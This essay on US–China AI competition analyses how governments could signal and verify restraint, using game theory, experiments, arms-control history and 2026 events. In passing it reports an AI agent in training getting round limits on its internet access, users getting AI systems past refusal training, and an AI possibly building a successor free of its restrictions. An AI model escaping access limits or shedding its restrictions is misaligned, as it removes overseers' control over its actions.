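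Some apparent responses came before the event that supposedly prompted them. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Almost nobody in Washington had tried the model by then, so Trump could hardly have been reacting to it, even though Sacks then said that R1 had proved him right.

China has responded to American controls by trying harder to make its own chips. Trump acknowledged this after Shenzhen, when he said that the Chinese would make chips themselves if America didn't sell them. But an expansionist China would want its own chips too. It would be stronger evidence of a spiral if one side slowed down and the other followed, which hasn't happened yet. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump refused, partly because he thought China would overtake the United States.

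Neither government is known to have offered the other verified parity. American leaders' statements suggest they would refuse it at present, since they describe leadership as the goal and want to keep the best chips from China. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has sometimes loosened its chip export controls, which a government determined to win at any cost would not do. But selling a rival somewhat better chips is still far short of allowing it to reach parity.

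China appears willing to share leadership in AI, but it is hard to tell what this shows about its aims, because China is behind and would gain from parity. It would reveal more by accepting a limit that would still bind it after it caught up. The United States could reveal more than China can now, because it would have to give up a lead to reach parity.

The threat has not clearly receded for either country, so the evidence on the third test is only partial. Biden's officials restricted chips partly because they feared that China would reach AGI first. Several of Trump's officials rejected that fear but kept the goal of beating China, which suggests that the fear was not the only motive. They also relaxed some of the controls, as one would expect if that fear had been part of the reason for them.

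Beijing kept pushing for Chinese chips when American pressure eased. After Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. An expansionist China might have done that to prepare for a longer contest, but a China that only wanted security might have done the same because it expected Washington to reverse the decision. Washington did tighten the rules again in November 2026.

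## Which signals could separate restraint from concealed racing?

A government that held back would still have to convince the other that it had, and a government racing in secret would try to look just as convincing. In the example used earlier, Washington valued mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race by both sides at 2, and holding back while Beijing raced at 0. It would therefore hold back only if it thought Beijing was at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance is about how two security seekers could raise each other's confidence past such a threshold.

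Being exploited leaves Washington 2 points worse off than a race by both sides, while mutual restraint leaves it only 1 point better off than racing alone. The threshold is the first difference divided by the sum of the two, 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or two thirds. If Washington kept enough capability in reserve to raise the value of being exploited from 0 to 1, the threshold would fall to one half. A government can therefore make restraint easier by limiting the damage cheating could do, even if it learns nothing new about its rival.

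To become two-thirds confident that Beijing is holding back, Washington needs a sign that a restrained Beijing would be more likely to give than a racing one. By Bayes' rule, the sign must be 1.33 times as likely if Washington starts at 60 per cent confidence, about 4.7 times as likely if it starts at 30 per cent, and 18 times as likely if it starts at 10 per cent. A friendly speech would not be enough in any of these cases, because a racing Beijing would give the same speech.

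### Stakes that are neither too high nor too low

Kydd's solution is for the two sides to cooperate on something modest before something important. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain why this should work even between states that deeply distrust each other. A security seeker and an expansionist state both lose by being exploited, but only the expansionist state would rather exploit its rival than cooperate, so a security seeker should always be willing to risk slightly more. The first issue has to be important enough that an expansionist state won't cooperate on it just to win trust, but not so important that even a security seeker is afraid to cooperate.

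Yoder and Haynes tested this with a two-round game. In the second round, a player with a security seeker's incentives earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting a partner, 33 cents if neither cooperated, and nothing if exploited. Players with an expansionist's incentives earned $1 for exploiting a partner and 67 cents for mutual cooperation. The first round paid these amounts multiplied by a factor that ranged from 0.2 to 2.

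Suppose a third of the players are security seekers. An expansionist who cooperates in the first round to seem harmless gives up 33 cents times the multiplier, whatever the partner does. In return, the expansionist may be able to exploit a trusting partner in the second round, which pays 67 cents more than mutual conflict. Only a third of partners are security seekers, so that chance is worth about 22 cents on average, and pretending loses money once the multiplier is above about 0.67.

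Cooperating in the first round costs a security seeker only 11 cents times the multiplier on average. It also earns them an average of about 22 cents, because two security seekers who have recognised each other can cooperate in the second round. Security seekers should therefore be willing to cooperate until the multiplier reaches 2. When the multiplier is between 0.67 and 2, a perfectly rational player who cooperates must be a security seeker.

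If only a tenth of the players are security seekers, the same calculation gives a range from 0.2 to 0.25. The range narrows but never disappears. For AI, the first round might be a six-month halt to one kind of training, and the second a lasting limit on the largest systems. Two very suspicious governments would have to choose a halt of almost exactly the right importance, although they probably wouldn't agree on how important either step was.

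The experiment involved 321 people, mostly undergraduates at Purdue University, and produced 8,046 observations. The researchers told each player the chance that their partner was a security seeker, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. After the first round, players earned 50 cents for correctly guessing their partner's type.

Kydd's mechanism worked only weakly. When the multiplier was 0.2, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in the first round were security seekers. At 2, nearly 85 per cent were, but security seekers were much less willing to cooperate. Pairs of security seekers did best at multipliers between these two. Even then, the share of these pairs that cooperated in the second round peaked at just over 40 per cent, or 54 per cent among those who started with high trust. In theory, all of them should have cooperated in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust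 and stakes.

Low trust led to more conflict than Kydd had expected. When players had only a one-third chance of meeting a security seeker, 60 to 80 per cent of pairs made up of two security seekers ended in conflict, even at intermediate stakes.

Some players were more afraid than the odds justified. Security seekers refused to cooperate in the first round 43.4 per cent of the time when cooperating was the better choice. With high trust and a multiplier of 0.6, cooperation earned an average of 91 cents and refusal 65 cents. Those who wrongly refused judged their partners correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

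Governments might do better than these students, who could not talk to their partners and met a new one each time. But governments also have much more to lose than a dollar, so they might do worse. The result weakens the case for a plan that relies on a rival drawing the right conclusion from one well-chosen concession.

### When the prize comes later

AI may also reduce how much a state must give up to feign restraint. In Kydd's game, an expansionist state gives up something valuable when it cooperates in the first round. Patell and Guest consider a United States that expects future AI to let it overpower any other country, an outcome they call trampling. If it planned to do this, it would give up very little by making a concession today compared with what it hoped to gain. In the game, this would be like a first round worth a hundredth of the second, in which almost any expansionist state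 would cooperate.

Whether a concession can show restraint depends on when the state incurs the costs and whether its later conduct changes them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies costly signals by these two criteria.

| | The state pays whatever it does later | The price depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| It pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| It pays later | Instalment cost | Tied hands |

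Quek tested four kinds of cost that could make a signal credible. If the United States builds a nuclear base in a country it has promised to defend, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. A leader who makes a public promise ties his hands, because he will be embarrassed if he breaks it. In Quek's example of a reducible cost, a government pays for a bomb shelter at once but loses less if it goes to war. In his experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. His examples are mainly of states trying to show that they will fight, so the results may not apply to states trying to show that they won't.

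Patell and Guest think sunk and instalment costs are poor evidence of restraint. A restrained state wants its rivals to believe it is restrained so that they won't attack. A racer wants them to believe this for the same reason, and also to gain time to finish its project. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a restrained state and 25 to a racer. Washington would then be willing to spend 8 on a joint safety laboratory with China whether it was restrained or racing, but it would spend 15 only if it was racing. Any price high enough to deter a racer would also deter a restrained state, even if the payments were spread over ten years.

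Gorbachev's withdrawal of tanks in 1988 removed something an attacker would have needed. A concession on AI would have to do the same to distinguish restraint from concealed racing. Closing data centres that a racer would need would be stronger evidence of restraint than spending the same amount on a laboratory, but only if the country had no others.

Tying hands should work better in principle, since only a state that breaks its promise faces a penalty. But a state might break its promise only after AI had made it much more powerful, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States had gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a state that cheats by refusing to cooperate later, but a country that could overpower them all might not care. Even a large fine might seem small to a country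 that AI had made many times richer.

The other difficulty, which they call the type-shift problem, is that a state's intentions may change after it sends an honest signal. Suppose Beijing rates the harm from a war to stop the American project at 10 and the harm from being overpowered by the United States at 100. It should then tolerate at most a 10 per cent chance that a peaceful American government will turn aggressive. At 5 per cent a year, as in the earlier example, the cumulative chance passes that limit in the third year. Appointing officials with a long record of respecting other countries' sovereignty might help a little. Regular talks might help more, because Washington could keep renewing its assurances, but a new president could still replace the officials and end the talks.

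Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure that AI could give anyone such power. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it could, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would use it to overpower China. Multiplied together, these put the danger at 15 per cent, above the 10 per cent limit. If modest signals lowered the chance that Washington would use the power this way to 30 per cent, the danger would fall to 9 per cent. Beijing would still be quite suspicious, but it would no longer have a reason to attack.

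### A forfeit that falls mainly on cheats

A state could also agree to forfeit something valuable if it is caught racing. In an example with the same values of 10 and 25, the state puts up a forfeit of 60. Inspectors catch a racer half the time and wrongly accuse a restrained state one time in ten.

| | Restrained state | Racer, caught half the time | Racer, caught one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
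| Value of being believed | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Average loss from the forfeit | 6 | 30 | 12 |
| Result | +4 | −5 | +13 |

When inspectors catch half of all racers, only the restrained state puts up the forfeit. When they catch only a fifth, a state that intends to race puts it up too, so the rival can't use the offer to tell which kind of state it faces.

If inspectors catch only one racer in five, a larger forfeit does not solve the problem. It would have to be more than 125 to deter a racer, but a restrained state would refuse anything above 100 because it might be wrongly accused. In general, for any forfeit to work, inspectors must be more than 2.5 times as likely to accuse a racer as a restrained state, because being believed is worth 2.5 times as much to the racer. Reducing false alarms can therefore help as much as improving detection. If inspectors still caught only one racer in five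 but wrongly accused only one restrained state in twenty, any forfeit between 125 and 200 would work.

The power-shift problem affects these figures too. If the racer expected to gain 250 instead of 25, the forfeit would have to exceed 500 even with the better inspectors, and no restrained state would put up more than 100.

The example also leaves out a racer that puts up the forfeit and then decides not to race. Its average loss would be only 6, so it might well do this if it valued being left in peace at more than 6. In the basic version of Patell and Guest's models, a large enough penalty makes both kinds of state hold back but does not show which is which. The two kinds behave differently only if the aggressive state would rather fight early than gain a decisive advantage and leave it unused.

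Restraint secured by a forfeitable deposit may be enough for the rival, which mainly needs the other side to hold back and can accept not knowing why. But the rival should expect that restraint to last only as long as the deposit is at risk. Beijing would be wrong to conclude from five years of American compliance that it could safely return the deposit.

### Who could fake each signal?

The same questions apply to the signals that the United States and China could actually send.

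| Signal | How a racer could fake it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Make the same promise | The public and the rival, but often only after the state breaks it |
| Open-weight release | Publish one model and keep a better one | Anyone can test the published model, but only insiders know about the other |
| Declared compute | Leave a site off the list | Inspectors and the rival's intelligence agencies |
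| Inspections | Open the known sites and race elsewhere | Inspectors at known sites, spies and defectors elsewhere |
| Escrow | Deposit something it can spare or take back | Whoever holds the deposit |
| Company pause | Stop one project and continue another | Staff and outside evaluators inside the company |

Pledges are the easiest signals to fake, but a government can make them harder to break. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, and could stop the Pentagon from hiding AI-based weapons from most members of Congress. The wording would matter because an AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A bill introduced in 2014 would not have covered such an attack, since it defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. New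 rules about AI weapons could also frighten Beijing by suggesting that Washington expected to have them soon.

An open-weight release lets anyone download a model's weights and cannot be reversed. A country that released its best model this way would give up any advantage the model provided. This would be evidence against a plan to monopolise AI, but it would show little about restraint, since a developer can share a dangerous capability as easily as a harmless one. A developer could also keep its best model secret. DeepSeek's release of R1 showed that it was willing to share that model, but American officials could have learned more by finding out whether DeepSeek or the Chinese government was using a better one in private.

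Releasing the weights also makes it harder to promise that a model will behave peacefully. Developers can train a model to refuse to help with an attack, but Patell and Guest note that someone with the weights can cheaply undo that training.

A declaration of compute is useful mainly because a rival can catch a false one. The methods for checking chips and sites determine how likely that is, and so whether a forfeit would deter cheating. If inspectors have a one in ten chance of finding a small hidden site, the forfeit in the example works only if they wrongly accuse honest states less than 4 per cent of the time. A racer that expected its hidden site to stay hidden might even volunteer for inspections at its known sites. Offering to let inspectors visit any site they named, at short notice, would be riskier for it.

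In escrow, a third party holds a deposit and returns it only if the depositor keeps its promise, so a state that broke its promise would actually forfeit something. Patell and Guest see three difficulties. The depositor could race once it got the deposit back. Nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be. And a state strong enough to overpower its rival might seize the deposit, if it could do so before the holder could destroy it.

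One proposed solution is to deposit AI chips abroad. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them over the internet, so it would never need to ask for them back. If the United States attacked, the host could shut down or destroy the chips. Both Washington and Beijing would need to trust the host, which would become a tempting target for spies from both.

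Chinese companies that rent American chips in Malaysia already have something slightly like a deposit at stake, because Washington can cut off their access. But the rule of November 2026 restricts that access whether or not China holds back on dangerous AI, and a deposit gives its owner a reason to behave well only if good behaviour protects it. To use chip access as a deposit, Washington would have to specify what conduct would preserve it, and then leave it in place as long as Beijing complied.

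### Giving up the ability to attack

A state could go further and make itself unable to do what its rival fears. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build AI systems that could not design new weapons or break into foreign networks, or that would refuse to do so even if the president ordered it. If Beijing could be sure of these limits, it would not need to know what American leaders wanted.

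Nobody knows how to build such a guarantee. Users regularly get AI systems to do things that their developers trained them to refuse. Beijing would have to check every powerful system it knew about and rule out the existence of others. A system that could not design weapons might still invent a material or a machine that someone else could turn into a weapon. It might also help to build a successor without the restriction, so each generation would have to pass the restriction on to the next. Patell and Guest warn that the ability to fix an AI system's aims permanently would be dangerous in itself, because developers might choose the wrong aims and be unable to correct them.

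They also discuss weapons that could fire only after an attack had begun. These would have to detect an attack, so their owner would have an incentive to fake one, and an enemy would have an incentive to hide one. A missile that switched itself off on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, since it would only have to detect its own location. But Beijing would still have to believe that Washington had no ordinary missiles left, or too few to matter.

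Another idea is a switch that would automatically cut power to important military data centres if the United States struck first. It resembles a provision of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could disable American defences if the switch worked without human approval, but if officials could override it, Beijing might expect them to. Patell and Guest consider these ideas speculative and think Washington would be very unlikely to accept them today.

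A more modest step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how American AI systems should behave. A government could do this soon and easily, but it could delete the passage later. Rules requiring it to announce any change would at least give Beijing some warning.

### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, American companies paused some of their own work, which gave outsiders a real case to judge. OpenAI said in August that it had paused, for two weeks, one kind of reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access, the company said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools.

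These pauses probably delayed OpenAI and cost it money, but they reveal little about whether it was racing. A company determined to win would also stop a model that its engineers couldn't control. Suppose a racing company would have had a 70 per cent chance of pausing and a restrained company an 80 per cent chance. An observer who had put the chance that OpenAI was restrained at 30 per cent should have raised it to only about 33 per cent.

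The pauses are even weaker evidence about the American government, which did not order them. In the same month as the second pause, Trump rejected calls to slow AI down. A Chinese official could accept that OpenAI's engineers were sincerely worried and still expect Washington to use whatever they built next.

A rival also could not have confirmed the pauses from outside. OpenAI could have used the idle chips to serve customers, so its data centres might have looked as busy as before. Its employees would have known whether training had stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. This could give outsiders a better view, but Beijing might not trust evaluators chosen by American companies.

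Chinese critics that September mainly targeted Amodei's essay rather than the pauses. A company that stops to fix a fault can be expected to pause only briefly, so a sceptic who dismisses a two-week pause as too short to matter has not shown that the company was lying about its reasons.

A pause would be better evidence of restraint if it continued after the engineers had fixed the problem, because a racer would then want to restart at once and would lose part of its lead with each further week. The evidence would also be stronger if the company named in advance the projects it was stopping and the date it would restart them, since outsiders could then notice if it started early or moved the work elsewhere.

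### Will the rival believe it?

People may not be persuaded by a signal that should persuade a rational observer. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals pushed opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to accept information that suits their existing beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't.

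Disagreement about China's intentions can widen somewhat even when nobody is biased. Suppose a restrained Chinese government is three times as likely as a racing one to make a particular concession. After seeing it, an American who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that China was restrained should raise that estimate to 75 per cent, while one who started at 5 per cent should rise only to about 14 per cent. The gap between them grows from 45 points to 61, although both have reasoned correctly. But a sceptic who doesn't update at all, as someone with a bad-faith image of China might not, is making a mistake.

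Hostile signals seem to persuade people more easily than friendly ones. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, people treated the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If officials react similarly, a small increase in China's military use of AI could cancel the effect of a much larger cut. Discounting a cut may be reasonable if it can be reversed quickly, as when troops can return or a paused training run can restart. It would make less sense if China had permanently destroyed its AI chips.

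People respond when a country's conduct changes. In *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, Powers and Strange (2023) asked 813 staff of American foreign policy think tanks and advocacy groups to read about an imaginary, undemocratic country that was becoming much more powerful. In some versions the country followed international norms on foreign aid, and in others it ignored them. The versions also varied in whether its leaders said they were satisfied with the existing international institutions or wanted more power in them.

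Of the respondents who read that the country followed the norms, 29.5 per cent considered it a threat to the United States, compared with 56.2 per cent of those who read that it broke them. The leaders' words made a much smaller difference on average. Speeches expressing satisfaction lowered the share who saw a threat by 14.9 percentage points when the country followed the norms, but had no detectable effect when it broke them. A parallel survey of 551 members of the public gave similar results.

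Reassuring words did not make either group more willing to give the country a larger role in international institutions. People could therefore feel less threatened and still be unwilling to give anything up. Foreign aid is also easier to judge than AI, because donors broadly agree on what good conduct looks like. An American official who read that China had built a large data centre would have no similar standard for judging it.

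Powers and Strange's results suggest that any real restraint by Washington would lose some of its value if Washington kept announcing a race for global dominance. They also suggest that Xi's talk of cooperation will do little to reassure Americans who think China is racing in secret. Both governments would do better to change what they build before they explain the change.

### Osgood's small steps

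In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States take a series of small conciliatory steps without waiting for an agreement with the Soviet Union. It would announce each step in advance, carry it out on schedule, and invite the Soviet Union to reply with a step of its own choosing. The United States would continue for some time even if the Soviet Union did not respond, and take larger steps if it did. It would keep its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack throughout, so no single step could be disastrous.

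President Kennedy did something similar on 10 June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and announced that the Soviet Union would stop making strategic bombers. By early August the two governments and Britain had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for Osgood's method. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier, and they had been discussing a test ban for years. The United States had also finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn, so it gave up little by stopping. The Soviet Union may have had little further use for new bombers.

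In Kydd's theory, the main weakness of small steps is that a racer can take them too. Suppose a restrained Beijing is 1.2 times as likely as a racing one to take each step. If each step were independent evidence, nine of them would raise Washington's belief in Chinese restraint from 30 per cent to just over two-thirds, enough to pass the threshold. But a racer that decided to fake the first step would probably fake the other eight as well, so Washington would learn hardly more from all nine than from the first.

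Small steps can still be worth taking because they limit the loss if the rival cheats. They may also reassure a rival who is afraid but not convinced of the worst. Announcing them beforehand avoids the common mistake of assuming that one's intentions are obvious. If a government says it will close one site in March and then does, its rival at least knows that the closure was deliberate and not caused by a power shortage.

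Osgood's plan is most likely to expose a racer if each step demands more than the last. Washington might begin by publishing a list of its largest data centres, then let Chinese experts count the chips at one of them, and invite Beijing to do the same. A racer could match both steps and keep racing. Washington could then stop a major training run for six months under outside supervision and ask Beijing to stop one of its own. If Beijing were racing, it would have to delay a project it badly wanted by six months or find an excuse to refuse.

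## How should a reciprocal commitment respond to a suspicious move?

A reciprocal commitment is a promise of restraint that a government keeps only while it believes its rival is keeping its own. Suppose Washington and Beijing have each stopped a major training run on these terms. Three months later, an American satellite shows a Chinese data centre giving off more heat than Beijing's declaration would explain. Engineers there may have restarted the run, or a Chinese company may be serving more chatbot customers. If Washington wrongly concludes that the run has restarted, the agreement could end even though both sides had kept it.

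### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose monitors check every month whether a rival is complying, and the rival breaks the agreement in 5 per cent of months. The monitors catch 80 per cent of violations but also raise an alarm in 10 per cent of innocent months. Over 1,000 months, they would get these results:

| | Months with a violation | Innocent months |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 |
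| Total | 50 | 950 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30 per cent, are real. The monitors are fairly accurate, but months without cheating are so common that a modest error rate produces more than twice as many false alarms as real ones. A state that never cheated would still set off at least one alarm in about 72 per cent of years.

A second, equally accurate check would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first check's. It would confirm 32 of the 40 real alarms and only about 9.5 of the 95 false ones, so about 77 per cent of confirmed alarms would be real. If the second check found nothing, the chance of a violation would fall to about 9 per cent. But a government that responded only when both checks indicated a violation would catch 64 per cent of violations instead of 80.

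Two analysts studying the same satellite picture are not independent, because whatever fooled one may fool the other. If the second analyst repeated half of the first one's false alarms, an alarm that both raised would be real only about 40 per cent of the time. Comparing the picture with electricity records or an inspector's visit would be more useful than asking a second analyst to study it.

Nobody knows how often the United States or China would break an agreement on AI, so officials would have to guess. An official who thought Beijing cheated in 20 per cent of months, rather than 5 per cent, would think a single alarm had about a 67 per cent chance of being real.

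### How sure a government should be

A government should respond when the expected harm of ignoring a violation is greater than the expected harm of punishing an innocent rival. If F is the cost of a false alarm, M is the cost of a missed violation and p is the probability that a violation has occurred, it should respond when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, and a single alarm does not reach it. If a missed violation is ten times worse, the threshold falls to one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. A single alarm is then more than enough, and even one that the second check failed to confirm falls just short.

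Fear of a decisive lead can lower the threshold further. If a missed violation is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is about 1 per cent. In the table, 10 of the 865 quiet months contain an undetected violation, or about 1.2 per cent. A government that weighed the two errors this way would retaliate even after a month in which its monitors found nothing, so it could not keep a reciprocal commitment. An official who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world could easily weigh them this way without exaggerating how hostile China is.

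He may still be using the wrong values for M and F. M should include only the harm that an immediate response would prevent. If Washington could wait a month for a second check and still catch up, M should include the harm from a month's delay but not from losing the race. If that delay were only twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 33 per cent, slightly above the 30 per cent that one alarm supports. F may also be larger than it looks. If Beijing knew it had complied, it would see American retaliation as the first violation and might respond in kind, so F should include the harm from everything that follows a false alarm.

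### Tit-for-tat with mistakes

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. This rule won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). A player earned 5 points for cheating a partner who cooperated, 3 if both cooperated, 1 if both cheated, and 0 for cooperating with a partner who cheated. These payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which only the prospect of later rounds gives a player a reason to cooperate.

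Tit-for-tat works less well when players misread each other. Suppose both countries cooperate in March, but Washington wrongly thinks Beijing cheated. Washington retaliates in April while Beijing is still cooperating. Beijing retaliates in May, when Washington is cooperating again, and they keep taking turns punishing each other. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave both players cheating every month. If players are as likely to mistake cheating for cooperation as the reverse, two strict tit-for-tat players will eventually cooperate only half the time and average 2.25 points. Rarer errors delay this result but don't change it.

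More sensitive monitoring can make matters worse. When the two kinds of error differ, two strict players cooperate in this share of rounds over the long run:

miss rate ÷ (miss rate + false alarm rate)

With the monitors described above, which miss 20 per cent of violations and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of innocent months, the two sides would cooperate two-thirds of the time. If the monitors missed only 5 per cent of violations, with no change in false alarms, cooperation would fall to one-third. A missed violation breaks a cycle of retaliation because the other side doesn't respond to it, and better monitors would make such misses rarer.

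Players can also forgive on purpose. In *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992), the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after the other player has cheated. With Axelrod's payoffs, it can forgive up to one act of cheating in three without letting the other player gain from occasional cheating. A player who cheats once earns 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the partner retaliates in the next round, the cheater earns 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. Since the partner retaliates two times out of three, the average loss is 2 points, which cancels the gain.

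If two players who want to cooperate are this generous, and each misreads one move in a hundred, they cooperate about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for strict players. With the much worse monitors in the table, the generous players cooperate about 88 per cent of the time.

A reciprocal commitment needs to limit forgiveness because the rival may be expansionist. A security seeker prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, so it would not gain by exploiting even a partner who forgave everything.

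### What forgiveness costs against a cheat

Against a rival that always cheats, a strict player is exploited once and then earns 1 point a round. A generous player still cooperates in a third of the rounds and earns nothing in them, so its average falls to 0.67. The rival's average rises from 1 to 2.33, but it could have earned 3 by cooperating, so forgiving one time in three does not make permanent cheating worthwhile.

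If monitors catch 80 per cent of violations, a strict government would take 1.25 months on average to retaliate against a rival that cheats every month, and a generous one would take about 1.9. Generosity raises the rival's chance of escaping retaliation for three months from under 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. That increase matters little if the rival needs two years to build something dangerous, but may be too risky if it needs only three months. Axelrod's game leaves out this power-shift problem because no player can win so much in one round that later rounds no longer matter.

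Governments are unlikely to forgive violations at random, but they can get a similar effect by retaliating with less than the violation they think occurred. Suppose Beijing wrongly believes that Washington has switched on 9,000 forbidden chips, and switches on 6,000 of its own in response. Washington answers with 4,000, and each later reply is two-thirds of the one before, so the retaliation shrinks toward zero. If each side matched the other exactly, that one mistake could lead them to keep retaliating with 9,000 chips indefinitely.

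A government can also stop a cycle of retaliation that its own mistake began. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod tested this in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), with a version of tit-for-tat that accepts retaliation for its own accidental cheating. Both this contrite version and a generous one did well. The contrite version still retaliates against deliberate cheating, but a player has to know that it made the mistake. It would work if a Chinese laboratory had disobeyed orders and Beijing found out, but not if American analysts had misread a satellite picture and still believed they were right.

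### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union had a forum, the Standing Consultative Commission, where they could discuss ambiguous moves before responding to them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, set up the commission, and the two governments also used it for a companion agreement that capped their missile launchers. Their delegations met privately in Geneva at least twice a year to discuss compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous".

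In 1978 the State Department reported to Congress on what the commission had discussed. In 1973 American intelligence had noticed new Soviet silos of an unusual design, which would have broken the cap if they were meant for missiles. Soviet delegates said the silos were launch-control centres. After gathering more intelligence, the Americans came to agree, and they closed the matter in 1977.

Soviet delegates also objected that the US Air Force was hiding missile silos from satellites by putting large shelters over them while crews worked. The Americans said the shelters kept out the weather, but in 1977 they reduced the shelters' size by almost half. They could make this concession without admitting that they had been hiding anything.

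The commission also dealt with a real violation. The Soviet Union had to dismantle old launchers as it brought new submarine missiles into service, and by March 1976 it was 41 launchers behind. Soviet delegates admitted the delay, promised to finish by June, and agreed not to start sea trials of any more missile submarines until then. They kept both promises. The United States lost nothing by waiting, because the pause in sea trials removed the advantage the Soviet Union would have gained from being late.

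The commission did less well when Soviet leaders would not admit what they had done. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow such a radar. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space and did not concede the violation until 1989.

Both governments could tolerate such slow discussions because each had well over a thousand long-range missiles, and a few extra silos would not have changed who could survive a war. An AI agreement could also use private meetings to discuss ambiguous cases without first calling them violations. But it could not take four years to settle each case if a rival might train a dangerous system in a few months.

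### Graded responses

A government has options between ignoring an alarm and tearing up the agreement. It can apply the threshold rule to each step separately, comparing the extra harm that step would do if the rival is innocent with the extra harm it would prevent if the rival has cheated. In this example, with invented figures, an unanswered violation would do 10 units of harm.

| Response | Extra cost if the rival is innocent | Extra harm prevented if it cheated | Threshold |
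|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |
| Suspend some chip licences for 30 days | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| End the agreement and resume training | 10 | 4 | 71% |

After one alarm, the chance of a violation is 30 per cent, and Washington should ask for an explanation and suspend the licences. If an independent second check confirms the alarm, the chance rises to 77 per cent and Washington has grounds to end the agreement. If the check finds nothing, the chance drops to 9 per cent. Washington should then restore the licences, though it still has reason to keep asking questions.

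The middle step is useful only if Washington can undo it. Chip deliveries can resume after a month's delay, but a country that restarts a training run for a month keeps whatever its model has learned. Refusing to let the rival's inspectors in would also be a poor early response, because it would increase the rival's suspicion just when both sides need better information.

Because a cheating state would try to use consultation to gain time, the agreement could give the accused state a fixed period, such as two weeks, to explain itself and allow a second check. Monitors should also keep count of earlier alarms. With the error rates used here, an innocent state has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of setting off at least three alarms in four months, while a state that cheats constantly has an 82 per cent chance. These figures assume that each month's errors are independent, but a harmless building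 that always looked strange would set off the alarm every time. Monitors would therefore need to find out whether the alarms shared a cause.

### Advance notice of buildouts

Governments could prevent many false alarms by announcing large data centres before construction starts. Suppose these notices explained four in five of the innocent events that would otherwise cause alarms. In the table of 1,000 months, false alarms would fall from 95 to 19, and about 68 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. That is nearly as good as adding a second independent check.

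A cheat could also send notices. If false notices about ordinary commercial projects hid half of the violations that monitors would otherwise catch, the monitors would catch only 40 per cent of all violations, and about half of the alarms would be real. A notice therefore has to include details that others can check, such as the site's expected power use, its owner and its opening date. Construction without a notice would then be more suspicious, because an honest builder could easily have explained it.

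European governments, the United States and Canada adopted a similar rule for armies at Stockholm in 1986, promising 42 days' notice of field exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The rule made it harder to mistake a large exercise for an invasion, but it would not have covered Able Archer, which mainly involved headquarters staff. A rule for AI would have the same gap. If it applied to sites that drew at least 10 megawatts, roughly the size at which they become hard to hide, it would reduce alarm about visible buildouts but would not cover smaller sites.

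### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

Washington and Beijing have begun to set up a way to talk about AI incidents, two years after their unproductive talks in Geneva. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

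The White House and Chinese descriptions of the agreement are almost identical, as the quotations in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and the channel is for "incidents". The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese statement calls it AI.

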